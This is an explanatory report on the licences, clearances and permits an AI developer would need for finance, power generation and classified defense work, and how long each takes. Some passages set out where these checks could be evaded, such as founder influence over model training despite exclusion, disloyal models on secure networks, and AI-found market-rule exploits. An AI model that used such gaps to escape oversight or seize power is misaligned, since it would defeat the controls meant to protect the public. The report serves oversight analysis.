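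A family office, a firm that manages the wealth of a single family, is exempt from registering as an investment adviser, whatever its size. To qualify, it must serve only family members, their trusts and charities, and certain others such as its own senior staff. Family clients must own it, family members or family entities must control it, and it can't present itself to the public as an investment adviser.

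The exemption could be valuable to the developer's founder, though it doesn't help the developer manage money for outside clients. If the founder sold $10 billion of his shares, his family office could invest the proceeds without filing a Form ADV, as the family office Archegos did. His office would still have to file the trading and ownership reports described above. If the developer charged the office for stock picks from the developer's model, the developer might itself count as an adviser.

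### Becoming a broker takes longer

An adviser can send its clients' orders to an outside broker. A developer that wants to carry out the orders itself has to register as a broker-dealer, meaning a broker, a dealer or both. It files Form BD, which covers the backgrounds of the firm and the people who run and control it, and the SEC has 45 days to grant the registration or start proceedings to deny it. But the firm can't open for business until it has also joined a self-regulatory organization (an industry body with legal authority over its members) and an investor protection fund, met state requirements and hired qualified staff.

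For most firms the industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It must process an application within 180 calendar days, according to FINRA's *After You Apply*. Staff have 30 days to send their first questions, the applicant has 60 days to answer, and each later round allows 30 days. All applicants must attend an interview. According to FINRA's *How to Become a Member*, the 180 days start only once the application is substantially complete, and a missed deadline can force the applicant to start over.

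Consultants who help firms apply give estimates within that limit. Quadrant Regulatory's *How Long Does a FINRA Membership Application Take* estimates four to six months for simple applications, and InnReg's *FINRA NMA Guide* estimates about 100 days for straightforward ones. Under FINRA's *Fast Track Approval Process*, unique or novel business models don't qualify for faster review, so a brokerage run largely by AI would probably wait longer. After firms complained of repeated requests for documents, FINRA introduced an improved application form in April 2026 but didn't change the rules of the review (FINRA, 2026). Few new firms are entering the industry. InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* counts 98 firms that joined FINRA in 2025 and 163 that left.

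FINRA asks for more detail about owners than the OCC does. Under FINRA's *Guidance for New Member Applications (NMA)* (2025), the applicant must name every direct and indirect owner, however small the stake, with exact percentages that add up to 100. It must also show where its capital came from, for example with three months of complete, unredacted bank statements. The lawyers who each held 8 percent of a bank for someone else could not avoid disclosure here by staying below a reporting threshold, and their bank statements might show who gave them the money.

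A firm that runs an electronic platform must have a finished version ready to demonstrate on the day it applies. FINRA staff expect to see how a customer signs up, how a trade goes through and how the firm supervises it. They examine the technology more closely than the OCC's application form requires, but they see only the product that customers will use, not what else the underlying model can do.

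Much of the application concerns the firm's staff and owners. Each person who will carry out trades must pass an exam and file a Form U4 with their work and disciplinary history. Most staff must give fingerprints. Supervisors need one year of direct experience or two years of related experience. The firm's written procedures must identify who performs each check. FINRA also asks the firm to provide, if possible, statements from unregistered owners that they will stay out of daily management, including hiring and firing. A founder who wants to run the brokerage must therefore qualify or leave the work to people who have.

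An AI system might easily pass the securities licensing exam, but it can't register, because the registration form is for individuals. FINRA requires the person mainly responsible for designing a trading algorithm at a member firm to register. If an AI system designed the algorithm, the firm would presumably have to name whoever directed the work. An AI developer that trades only its own money through someone else's brokerage isn't a FINRA member, so it doesn't have to name anyone.

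### Running an exchange

A developer could also try to run a market where others trade. For futures and other derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), it needs designation as a contract market from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC has 180 days to review an application, but Katten's *So You Want To Apply To Become A CFTC-Registered Designated Contract Market* notes that this period begins only when the application is "materially complete". Unfinished supplier agreements or gaps in the testing plan can keep the period from starting.

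For years, real waits were much longer than 180 days.

| Exchange | Application | Designation | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Titan | March 2020 | December 2025 | 5 years 9 months, with a withdrawal in 2023 |
| Aristotle | October 2021 | September 2025 | About 3 years 11 months |
| QCX | June 2022 | July 2025 | About 3 years 1 month |
| Railbird | January 2023 | June 2025 | About 2 years 5 months |
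| Xchange Alpha | July 10, 2025 | January 30, 2026 | 204 days |
| JuiceX | Listed as pending January 27, 2026 | July 24, 2026 | 178 days |

The starting dates for Aristotle, QCX and Railbird come from an older copy of the CFTC's public list, *Designated Contract Markets (DCM)*. Their designation dates come from DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Land Grab*, which adds that larger companies soon bought all three. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Xchange Alpha, called its client's 204-day approval the fastest on record. JuiceX later took less time, at least when measured from its first appearance on the CFTC's list of pending cases.

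Official rules don't explain the change, since the 180-day period also applied to the slow cases. Gemini (2025) thanked President Trump when its approval finally came and presented the approval as part of his digital asset policy. A developer that plans around the recent pace is assuming that the agency's leaders will stay as welcoming as they are now.

An applicant has to show the CFTC how it will govern the exchange, watch for abuses, pay its costs and keep its systems running. It also has to disclose its owners, but the public may not learn who they are. DeFi Rate's *JuiceX Wins CFTC Exchange Approval as Job Postings Reveal Retail Prediction Market Plans* traced JuiceX through a holding company to a Delaware corporation, JuiceX Inc., but could not trace its ownership further. JuiceX had given the CFTC its ownership information and asked the agency to keep it confidential. It had also withheld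 documents about its board, finances and outside contracts.

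## Which permissions stand between an AI company and its own power supply?

An AI developer can get federal permission to trade electricity in about two months, but the approvals for a new plant and its connection to the grid often take years. To get power sooner, a developer can burn gas next to its data center, and at least one did so before it had an air permit.

In much of the country, power companies generate electricity and sell it in wholesale markets, where utilities buy it for homes and businesses. Roy's *New Power Players* explains that trading companies work between the two and profit from price differences. An AI developer could take on any of these roles or generate power only for itself.

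| Activity | Main permissions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trading wholesale power | Market-based rate authority | FERC |
| Owning a plant that sells to the grid | Market-based rate authority, state certificate or siting approval, air permit if it burns fuel, grid connection agreement | FERC, state and local agencies, the grid operator |
| Running a plant for one's own site | Air permit if it burns fuel, often state or local siting approval | State and local agencies |
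| Serving the public as a utility | Certificate or franchise | Usually the state utility commission |

A nuclear plant also needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whoever uses the power.

The last activity is the hardest to enter, and an AI developer needs it least. Many states give each utility a monopoly in its territory, so a newcomer can't get a certificate there, and a developer that sold spare power to a neighboring factory could break the law. Other states have opened part of the business to competition. Utilities there run the wires, while independent companies own the power plants and risk losing money on them, according to Heatmap.

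### Two months to become a power trader

Technology companies want permission to sell power mainly because they buy so much of it. Builders usually can't finance a new plant until someone signs a long contract for its output. Urvi Parekh, Meta's head of global energy, says in Energy Connects' *Meta Looks to Power Trading to Support Its AI Energy Needs* (2025) that plant builders and investors find too few buyers willing to sign such contracts. Suppose Meta commits to buy 500 megawatts from a planned plant, and its data centers end up using only 400. If it has permission to sell power, it can resell the other 100.

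A company needs market-based rate authority from FERC to sell wholesale power at negotiated prices. It files a tariff, which sets out the terms of its sales, and an application showing that neither it nor its affiliates have too much market power. FERC considers both horizontal market power, which is control of so much generation that a company can push up prices, and vertical market power, which is the ability to keep competitors out, for example by controlling transmission lines or fuel supplies.

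The Federal Power Act normally requires 60 days' notice before new rates take effect, and they take effect even if FERC does nothing in that time. Unlike a bank regulator, FERC can't hold up an applicant by not deciding, but its staff can ask for missing information and restart the 60 days when the answer arrives. FERC can also shorten the wait. A company called Atlas VIII applied on November 12, 2025, and asked to start the next day, according to a GovInfo notice.

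The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) took 59 days to authorize kWantix Trading Fund I, an energy trader with no power plants, to sell electricity at market-based rates. kWantix applied on June 18, 2019, and FERC approved the application on August 16. FERC's *Order Granting Market-Based Rate Authorization and Request for Waivers* (2019) backdated the authorization to July 1, eight days before the deadline for public comments.

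The ownership review was brief. kWantix told FERC that it belonged to kWantix, LLC, which belonged to Moody Aldrich Partners, LLC. Only three individuals, whom FERC's order doesn't name, each owned at least 10 percent of that company. An applicant for this authority doesn't have to send fingerprints, career histories or its owners' bank statements. FERC generally treats a company as an affiliate only when the stake is at least 10 percent of the voting shares. It accepted kWantix's account of its market power "based on Applicant's representations".

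The consumer group Public Citizen questioned kWantix's trading history, citing a press report that the company was trading power as early as January 2015, more than four years before it applied. kWantix replied that in the Midwestern market it had made only virtual trades, which never lead to delivery of power. In a virtual trade, a company might buy 100 megawatt-hours at $40 each in the auction for the next day, then sell them back at $55 on the day, for a profit of $1,500. FERC confirmed that such trades need no separate authority, because the trader has already signed an agreement to follow the grid operator's rules.

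A developer whose model predicts power prices unusually well could therefore start making money from it without FERC's permission, which it would need only when it began to sell actual power. It would still have to join the market and show the grid operator that it could cover its losses.

### How FERC measures market power

FERC uses two tests for horizontal market power, both based on uncommitted capacity, which is generating capacity the seller hasn't already promised to someone. A seller fails the pivotal supplier test if buyers couldn't meet their needs at the yearly peak without its plants. It fails the market share test if it has 20 percent or more of the uncommitted capacity in any season.

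In a hypothetical region, all sellers have a total of 10,000 MW of uncommitted capacity throughout the year, and buyers need 8,500 MW at the peak. An AI developer owns 1,200 MW of that capacity. The other sellers have 8,800 MW, which is enough to meet the peak, so the developer isn't pivotal. Its share is 12 percent, so it passes the second test too.

Now suppose the developer owns 1,700 of the 10,000 MW. The other suppliers can offer only 8,300 MW, which is 200 MW less than buyers need, so the developer could set the price for the shortfall. It fails the pivotal supplier test even though its share is only 17 percent.

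A seller that passes both tests is presumed to lack horizontal market power, though opponents can try to rebut that presumption. A seller that fails one can submit further evidence in its favor. Established utilities can fail too. In October 2025, FERC opened a proceeding on whether Idaho Power could keep charging market-based rates in its home area after it failed some of the market share tests, according to FERC's *Summaries October 2025 Commission Meeting* (2025). A seller that loses such a case may have to charge prices based on its costs.

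The two tests measure generating capacity in megawatts, so a trader without plants has no capacity to measure. Since 2019, FERC has also let most sellers skip the tests in regions where the grid operator runs the main power markets and an independent monitor watches for abuse. The largest of these operators is PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest.

### Meta and Google

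Meta applied through a subsidiary called Atem Energy. The GovInfo notice shows that Atem filed on September 16, 2025, and asked to start on November 16, one day beyond the standard 60-day period. The public had until October 7 to comment. The application, as the American Public Power Association quotes it, described a company "formed to act as a power marketer" that owned no plants or power lines, so its market-power case was probably nearly as simple as kWantix's.

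On November 24, eight days after the requested starting date, Energy Connects still listed Meta and Microsoft among the companies seeking approval. Apple already had approval. Parekh said Meta would first work with outside partners and learn the business from them, then trade on its own, mainly in PJM and the neighboring Midwestern market, MISO.

Google's subsidiary Google Energy has had permission to sell wholesale power since 2010. *Regulator determines Google a wholesale power seller in PJM area* (Wallace, 2026) reports that FERC placed it in Category 2 for the PJM region in October 2026. The new status doesn't give Google any new right to sell power, but it does require Google Energy to update its market-power analysis on a regular schedule. Category 1 sellers, which have no more than 500 MW in a region and no significant transmission lines, are exempt from the scheduled updates.

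All of these sellers must report their sales to FERC every quarter and tell it about important changes, such as the purchase of a power plant. If a seller doesn't file its quarterly reports, FERC can fine it or revoke the seller's authority. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, finds the current reporting inadequate. Its paper *Mobilize Authority Under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to Oversee Data* calls for FERC to be obliged to require disclosure when a power seller is affiliated with a data center.

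### Years to build and connect a plant

The owner of a new power plant has little trouble with the federal paperwork. It needs the same market-based rate authority as a trader, and if it sells only at wholesale, it can avoid some rules on utility holding companies by certifying its own status. The Federal Register's *Combined Notice of Filings 1* (2026) lists one such filing, a "Notice of Self-Certification" made by a company called Felix 2 in May 2026. The long waits are for approvals from states, air regulators and grid operators.

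Most states require approval for a large power plant or transmission line before construction starts. A utility usually needs a certificate that the public needs the project, since customers will pay for it. Meta's data center campus in Louisiana depends on three new gas plants that the utility Entergy is to build. The state approved the plants in August 2025, about ten months after Entergy applied. Approval for long power lines can take far longer because each state and landowner on the route may object. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006 and began construction in 2023.

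States also approve special deals between utilities and large customers. Google negotiated a contract for its Fort Wayne data center that would transfer some generating capacity from Google to an Indiana utility. According to testimony in an order of the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026), the contract takes effect only when the commission approves it.

A plant that sells to the grid must wait for the grid operator to study how its power would affect the network, and then must often pay for upgrades. Plants finished in recent years typically took about five years to go from requesting a connection to producing commercial power. Many other applicants dropped out.

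A data center also needs a grid connection to draw power. White & Case notes that FERC had historically left these connections to utilities and states. In June 2026, FERC took a larger role and ordered six regional grid operators to defend or revise their rules for large customers within 60 days. Requests for power can now take years to process, and the aim is to handle them within 90 days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*.

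To use the faster route, data centers must pay for the grid upgrades they need, and they may have to bring their own power or use less when the grid is under strain. States still control retail rates and terms, as AP's *Federal Regulators Order Grid Operators to Speed Power to Energy-Hungry AI Data* (2026) reports. Faster connections don't add electricity. In some areas, companies are building data centers faster than power plants, and AP's *Federal regulators back Trump’s plan to speed power to energy-hungry AI data* (2026) notes that the order can do little about that.

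A plant that burns gas also needs an air permit, usually from a state or local agency. For a major source of pollution, the Clean Air Act requires the permit before construction begins. The agency has up to a year to decide once the application is complete. Smaller plants can often get a simpler permit in less time, so companies have a reason to keep a project's official emissions below the threshold for a major source.

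Utility commissioners review whether the public needs a power plant and who will pay for it, while air regulators assess its emissions. Either review can take long enough to use up a large part of a developer's private lead.

### Nuclear licenses

Permissions are slowest for nuclear power. Under the old system, the owners of Georgia's Vogtle plant applied for a license for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first reactor entered service in 2023.

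Recent reviews have been shorter. Kairos Power applied in 2021 to build Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee, and got its construction permit a little over two years later. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a commercial reactor in Wyoming and got its permit about two years later. But these permits cover only construction, and each company needs a separate operating license before it can run its reactor.

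In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set firm deadlines of 18 months for deciding applications to build and operate new reactors, and 12 months for applications to keep existing ones running. The NRC has until November 2026 to finish the new rules. Judging by recent cases, the order would save a builder several months on each application, but the reactor would still take years to build. OpenAI told FERC that China had 34 reactors under construction and the United States had none.

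A company can save time by restarting a closed reactor, but there are very few of them. NextEra Energy plans to restart the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which closed in 2020, and Google has agreed to buy most of its power. FERC waived some of the Midwestern grid's rules so that the plant could return by the end of 2029, according to RTO Insider. Even a restart will probably take longer than most companies' private leads in AI would last.

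Nuclear law also limits who can own a reactor. The NRC may not license one to a company that it knows or has reason to believe is foreign owned, controlled or dominated. Congress relaxed this rule in 2024 for owners from India and most wealthy democracies, if the NRC finds no threat to security. The change doesn't cover the sovereign wealth funds of the Persian Gulf, which have put billions of dollars into American AI developers. A small stake without special rights wouldn't normally amount to control, but a developer with such investors should expect questions about what it promised them.

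### Power plants next to the data center

A developer can avoid much of the wait for a grid connection by generating power on its own site. It doesn't need market-based rate authority if it sells none of that power, and no grid operator has to study the site if it isn't connected to the grid.

Most data centers want some connection to the grid as a backup. FERC was wary of these arrangements at first. In November 2024 it rejected an amended agreement for the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where Amazon had a data center next to the reactors and wanted more of their power. Mondaq's *From Rejection to National Rulemaking* calls this the foundational decision on the subject.

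A year later FERC was far more welcoming, and in December 2025 it told PJM to create new kinds of grid service for data centers attached to power plants. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives FERC's example of a data center that needs 1,000 MW and has 900 MW of generation beside it. The data center could buy just 100 MW of firm service, and PJM would have to plan for only that much, as long as the equipment can stop the data center from drawing more. A customer that eventually wants full service can start early on an interim basis if it accepts that PJM may cut its supply until the upgrades are ready. FERC largely upheld these rules in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026).

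A bill in Congress, the DATA Act, would go further by exempting certain self-contained power systems from FERC regulation, federal reliability requirements and some corporate ownership requirements. McGuireWoods' *2026 Regulatory Outlook* points out that the bill would not give anyone the right to build such a system where state law forbids it.

On-site gas plants still need air permits, but Elon Musk's company xAI ran its first Memphis data center for about a year before getting one. The data center opened in the summer of 2024, before the local utility could supply all the power it needed, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The company maintained that temporary turbines didn't need a permit during their first year. Environmental lawyers disagreed and counted as many as 35 turbines on the site. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15.

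The dispute then moved to a second site, xAI's data center complex south of Memphis. Heatmap reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, has sued the company over the gas turbines that power the complex, alleging that the turbines are polluting the air illegally.

xAI used the electricity while others argued about the permit, whoever is right about the law. A turbine can run without a permit, but a company can't run a bank without a charter in the same way, because other banks and the payment systems won't deal with it. The maximum federal fine for an air violation is a little over $120,000 a day, or about $45 million a year for a single continuing violation, which is small compared with the billions a large AI data center costs. A court order to turn the turbines off would hurt the company much more, but by then it might have finished training the model it wanted.

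### American Efficient

A company that has entered a power market can abuse it for years. In April 2026, FERC ordered six affiliated companies, known together as American Efficient, to give up nearly $410 million in profits, plus interest, and pay a $722 million penalty for conduct that had begun in 2014.

American Efficient sold into capacity markets, in which grid operators pay companies now for a promise to supply power in the future. A company could also earn these payments by promising to reduce demand, such as by getting people to use more efficient light bulbs. American Efficient bought sales data on bulbs, refrigerators and similar products from retailers such as Home Depot and Walmart for an average of ten cents a product. It estimated how much electricity the products would save and sold those savings to the grid operators PJM and MISO. According to National Law Review's *FERC Imposes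 $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged ‘Brazen’ Capacity Market Fraud* (2026), the company took in about $473 million from PJM and $15.5 million from MISO, and kept 84 percent as profit.

FERC concluded that American Efficient had sold something it didn't own and had caused no additional savings. The company had no contract with the people who used the bulbs, and FERC says the company never checked whether anyone had installed them. FERC also found that the scheme broke the federal ban on market manipulation.

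American Efficient maintains that it owned what it sold. It argues that the right to be paid for an efficient product's energy savings exists from the day the product leaves the factory, and that the shop keeps this right when it sells the product and can sell the right separately to American Efficient. FERC answered that a bulb saves no electricity until a customer installs it, so the right begins only then and belongs to the customer.

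New England's grid operator partly disqualified the company in 2019, and MISO shut it out in March 2021. FERC began to investigate that May, after the independent monitors of PJM and MISO reported the company, and took nearly five years to issue its order. The business needed only sales data, some statistics and a close reading of the market's rules, all of which a capable AI system could supply. An AI developer could look for many such openings at once, and FERC would have to investigate each one.

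American Efficient argued in court that FERC's procedure violated its constitutional right to a jury trial. The court rejected the challenge because FERC can only assess a penalty, according to Troutman Energy Report. To enforce the penalty, the government must prove its case from the beginning to a federal jury.

PJM barred energy-efficiency savings from its capacity auctions, starting with the one for 2026/2027, and a federal appeals court upheld the change in February 2026, as Troutman Energy Report notes.

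## What does classified defense work demand of a company and its leaders?

A company can't start classified work before it is cleared, because the government controls the classified information and decides who sees it. For most defense contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants a facility clearance to the company and a personal clearance to each person who will handle classified information. Personal clearances take six to eight months on average, and the company can't get a final facility clearance until its top managers have their personal clearances.

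### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company first needs a sponsor, either a government agency or a cleared contractor. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, part of the federal industrial security rules, lets the sponsor act as early as the bidding stage if the company needs classified information to compete. An AI developer with no government customer and no defense partner can't start the process, however rich it is. But it needs only one sponsor, so one agency's distrust won't necessarily keep it out.

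The company must also exist under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest and lawful business. It must employ enough cleared people to run its security program. This requirement would matter to a developer that has automated most of its work, since only humans can hold clearances.

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it sends the company a welcome email. According to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, the company then has 20 days to submit its governance documents and forms, and 45 days to submit its managers' fingerprints and requests for investigation. Neither deadline applies to DCSA. In later stages, DCSA staff look for signs of risk and negotiate remedies with the company, according to the agency's briefing for small businesses (DCSA, 2024).

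Paperwork mistakes cause many delays. According to older figures from JD Supra, DCSA rejected more than half of sponsorship packages and 70 percent of packages for new or upgraded clearances. The latter went through two and a half rounds on average.

The company discloses its foreign ties on one of the forms, the SF 328. It must report foreign owners with 5 percent or more of any class of its shares, directors and executives who aren't US citizens, debts to foreign lenders, and large amounts of income from foreign customers. It must also report if 10 percent or more of its voting shares are held by nominees or in another way that conceals the beneficial owner. Three lawyers who each held 8 percent as nominees would together exceed that threshold, but the company can report the arrangement only if it knows about it.

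### When a founder can't get a clearance

Every cleared company needs a senior management official accountable for the whole operation, a facility security officer who runs daily security, and an insider threat official who looks for employees who might leak secrets or do other harm. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) requires these officials to be cleared to the same level as the company and, except in unusual cases, to be US citizens. One person can fill more than one of these posts.

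The senior management official must stay fully informed about the company's classified operations and can't delegate accountability for them. So even if AI systems do nearly all of a developer's military work, at least one person the government has vetted is supposed to know what those systems are doing.

DCSA also considers majority owners and anyone else who can influence the company's management or its classified contracts. It can require them to get clearances or let the company exclude them. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution stating that the person won't have access to classified information and isn't in a position to harm the company's performance of classified contracts.

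Suppose a founder owns 60 percent of an AI developer, runs it as chief executive and can't get a clearance. He would have to give the post of senior management official to someone with a clearance, and the board would have to exclude him from access to classified information. He could keep his shares and profits. DCSA could refuse the facility clearance if it didn't believe the company could exclude him in practice.

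The developer could instead put its classified work in a subsidiary with its own cleared managers. DCSA assesses a parent and its subsidiary separately, and the subsidiary's board can exclude the parent by resolution, just as it can exclude a person. But if DCSA decides that the parent needs a clearance too, the parent must get one at the same level or higher, and the founder faces the same problem.

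Exclusion protects documents better than it limits control of an AI system. A founder who never sees a classified page may still decide how the company trains the model that its subsidiary supplies to the military. The board would then struggle to state truthfully that he can't affect the classified work. DCSA could reject the exclusion on that ground, but only if its officials understood how much influence he had over the training. They won't learn this from the SF 328, which covers shares, positions and money.

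The insider threat program has a related weakness, because the senior management official appoints the person who runs it. If that official is the threat, the official's own appointee has to report it.

### What foreign owners have to give up

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreigner has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose secrets or harm a classified contract. The remedies become more severe as the foreigner's power grows:

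| Remedy | When it may be enough | What the foreign owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has no right to a board seat | Any access to the company's classified information |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but doesn't control the company | The same access, and some privacy, since a cleared outsider joins the board |
| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | A majority on the board |
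| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | Its votes, which go to cleared US citizens |
| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | Its votes and legal title to its shares |

Remedies can become necessary once a foreign stake reaches 5 percent, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British investor who owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock and can't appoint a director. His stake can be handled with a resolution in which the board names him and describes his shares, and the board then certifies every year that the resolution still works. A Danish corporation with 25 percent and the right to a board seat calls for a security control agreement. A Persian Gulf wealth fund that bought 6 percent of an AI developer, with no board seat or special rights, would probably lose very little under such remedies.

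Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps a direct say in running the business, but the company may have trouble getting the most sensitive information, including Top Secret material, intelligence sources and some nuclear secrets. The government may first have to decide that giving the company access is consistent with the national interest. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) dropped this step for certain companies from close allies, as Congress had required.

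A proxy agreement or a voting trust takes far more control away from the owner but doesn't limit the company's access to classified information. The proxy holders or trustees sit on the board and run the company independently of the owner. They must be US citizens who live in the country, hold clearances and have no previous ties to the company or its owner. The owner still receives the profits and may keep a veto over a few decisions, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of most of the company's assets.

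The company also needs a government security committee, a permanent group of cleared directors, unless it operates under a board resolution. The facility security officer works under the committee's authority, and managers can't replace the officer unless the committee's chairman agrees. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year. The company may also have to separate its computer networks and offices from those of its foreign parent.

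None of these remedies applies to an American owner. A US citizen who founded and wholly owns a company can keep every vote and choose its security officers himself. As a result, a developer with a Danish company represented on its board could have more independent security oversight than one wholly owned by an American planning a coup.

The rules are stricter for new applicants than for established contractors. If the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency finds that an applicant is under foreign ownership, control or influence, the applicant gets no classified information until a remedy is in place. A contractor that already has a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates a remedy in good faith, as long as no classified information seems to be at risk.

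### What the government asks a person

Anyone who needs a personal clearance fills in the SF-86, a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages. Applicants generally list their relatives and their homes and jobs for the past ten years. They report close contacts with foreigners over the past seven years, foreign travel, dealings with foreign governments, and property or businesses abroad. They also answer questions about bankruptcies, unpaid taxes, overdue debts, arrests, drug use, alcohol problems and misuse of computer systems.

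Applicants must also state whether they have ever knowingly taken part in activities designed to overthrow the US government by force. Few licensing forms deal with coups so directly. A plotter would presumably lie, but the lie would be a crime, and a colleague might tell investigators the truth. The question covers only past activities involving force, so someone who planned to take power through persuasion or hacking might convince himself that he could honestly answer no.

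Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know him. Some intelligence work also requires a polygraph. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* limits the role to people with a current polygraph. A company's security officer can check an employee's SF-86 for completeness but can't share the answers with anyone else in the company, so a founder has no legitimate way to find out what his staff told the government.

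Officials then judge whether the risks are acceptable, a step known as adjudication. The head of a large AI company might have to report foreign investors, business trips and friends in a dozen countries. None of these would automatically disqualify that person, but investigators would have a lot to check.

After a person gets a clearance, the government uses continuous vetting to search criminal, financial and other records for new problems. Previously, it typically reinvestigated people every five years. Cleared employees must also report foreign travel and contacts, and their companies must report adverse information about them.

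DCSA has about 984,000 industry enrollments in continuous vetting, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruiting site. At a meeting with the agency, contractors complained that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. An unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new program even while they keep working on their current one. Automated checks are good at finding arrests and debts, but they wouldn't flag an executive with a clean record who quietly decides to misuse his company's AI.

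### How long clearances take

The newest figures that DCSA has presented for industry applicants in 2026 are averages for all cases:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Officials now take longer to decide a case than investigators take to look into it. But DCSA changed how it measures processing times, so the totals don't show how much the process has slowed. Earlier in the year, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, but those figures left out the slowest tenth of cases.

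Other official numbers are lower still. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) gives 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, for the fastest 90 percent of cases across the government. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, counts five official measures that cover different parts of the process, and notes that the Secret figure was 104 days in the previous quarterly report. The Government Accountability Office also found in December 2025 that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*. A developer planning around any of these averages should allow plenty of extra time.

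DCSA publishes deadlines for facility clearances but no typical total time, which can be roughly estimated from the average times for personal clearances. If a company submits its managers' requests on day 45 and each case takes the average time, a Secret facility clearance would take about eight months from the welcome email (45 days plus 197), and a Top Secret one about nine and a half months (45 days plus 243). Finding a sponsor and negotiating over any foreign owners could add to this, and the company has to wait for the manager whose case takes longest.

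A company can save most of this time by hiring managers who already have clearances, because DCSA normally accepts an earlier investigation at the right level. DCSA can also grant interim clearances to both companies and people before the investigations are finished. A person can get one only if there is no adverse information about him, and it normally lasts no more than a year. If DCSA withdraws a key manager's interim clearance, he can't appeal, and the company must remove him from his post or lose its own interim clearance.

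So the averages apply best to a founder who has never held a clearance and insists on running the classified work himself. If he leaves that work to experienced outsiders, his company could start much sooner, but more people with no particular loyalty to him would know what it does.

### Separate permissions for weapons and cloud systems

A facility clearance doesn't permit a company to make weapons. A manufacturer of items on the US Munitions List, such as missiles and armed military drones, must register with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, even if it never exports anything. To register, the company must name its owners, directors and senior officers, and state whether foreigners own or control it. Registration usually takes weeks, and the company must renew it every year.

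If the tiny drones in the Forethought scenario were armed, the factory's owner would have to register with the government. But the government uses registration mainly to learn who makes weapons, and the company doesn't have to show why it should be allowed to make them. A chief executive who was about to attack the government would also be very unlikely to register.

The export rules could cause an AI developer more trouble in its daily work. A company that shows controlled technical data to a foreign employee, even inside the United States, is generally considered to have exported it and needs permission first. A developer with many foreign researchers would have to keep them away from much of its weapons work or apply for licenses.

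A company with a facility clearance still needs DCSA's approval to store classified material at its own site, and a government official must authorize each computer system that will process it. The Defense Information Systems Agency assesses whether a cloud service is secure enough for a given class of data, and the military customer then authorizes its own use of the service. Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers data up to Secret, as *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* explains.

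The authorization applies to the system, so a developer can reach classified users by putting its model on another company's approved platform. Anthropic did this with Palantir in 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024).

These reviews are designed to keep secrets from leaking. They are a poor defense against secret loyalties, because a disloyal model could run on a secure network. Officials would need to test the model itself to find such a loyalty.

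### Defense work without a clearance

Whether a contract requires a facility clearance depends on access to classified information, not on how powerful the product is. A developer without a clearance can sell the Pentagon office software, logistics planning, robots or AI systems for unclassified networks, as long as the work doesn't expose it to classified information. But a main contractor needs a clearance even if only its subcontractors see classified material, so a developer can't avoid the requirement by subcontracting the classified work.

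On May 7, 2026, the Pentagon proposed extending ownership checks to many unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million (*Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence*, Federal Register, 2026). Companies would have to file the SF 328 and be eligible in DCSA's database before winning a covered contract. If officials found a risk that could be reduced, the company would have 90 days from the award to put the remedy in place. After that, it would have three business days to report any change that might bring it under foreign influence. The rule could affect as many as 37,740 contractors and subcontractors, according to *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026).

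The proposed rule would generally exempt commercial products and services, which could include much of what AI developers sell. A $50 million contract for custom military robots would probably fall under the rule, while a $50 million subscription to a standard AI service probably wouldn't. A senior Pentagon official could still bring the subscription under the rule if it posed a risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. Torres Trade Law's *DoD’s Discretionary Power To Pull “Commercial” Companies Into FOCI Review* points out that the proposal doesn't clearly define what counts as sensitive.

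CODSIA (2026), a coalition of defense industry associations, agreed that the Pentagon should be able to know who ultimately owns its contractors, but objected to the draft rule. The comment period closed on July 6, 2026, and the rule is not yet final, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Unclassified Defense Contractors*. Even once final, it would mostly expose foreign influence, so a developer with only American owners would have little to report.

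### Which AI developers have clearances?

There is no public list of cleared companies, and the rules forbid companies from using their facility clearances in advertising. But companies may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, so job postings are some of the best public evidence of who is cleared.

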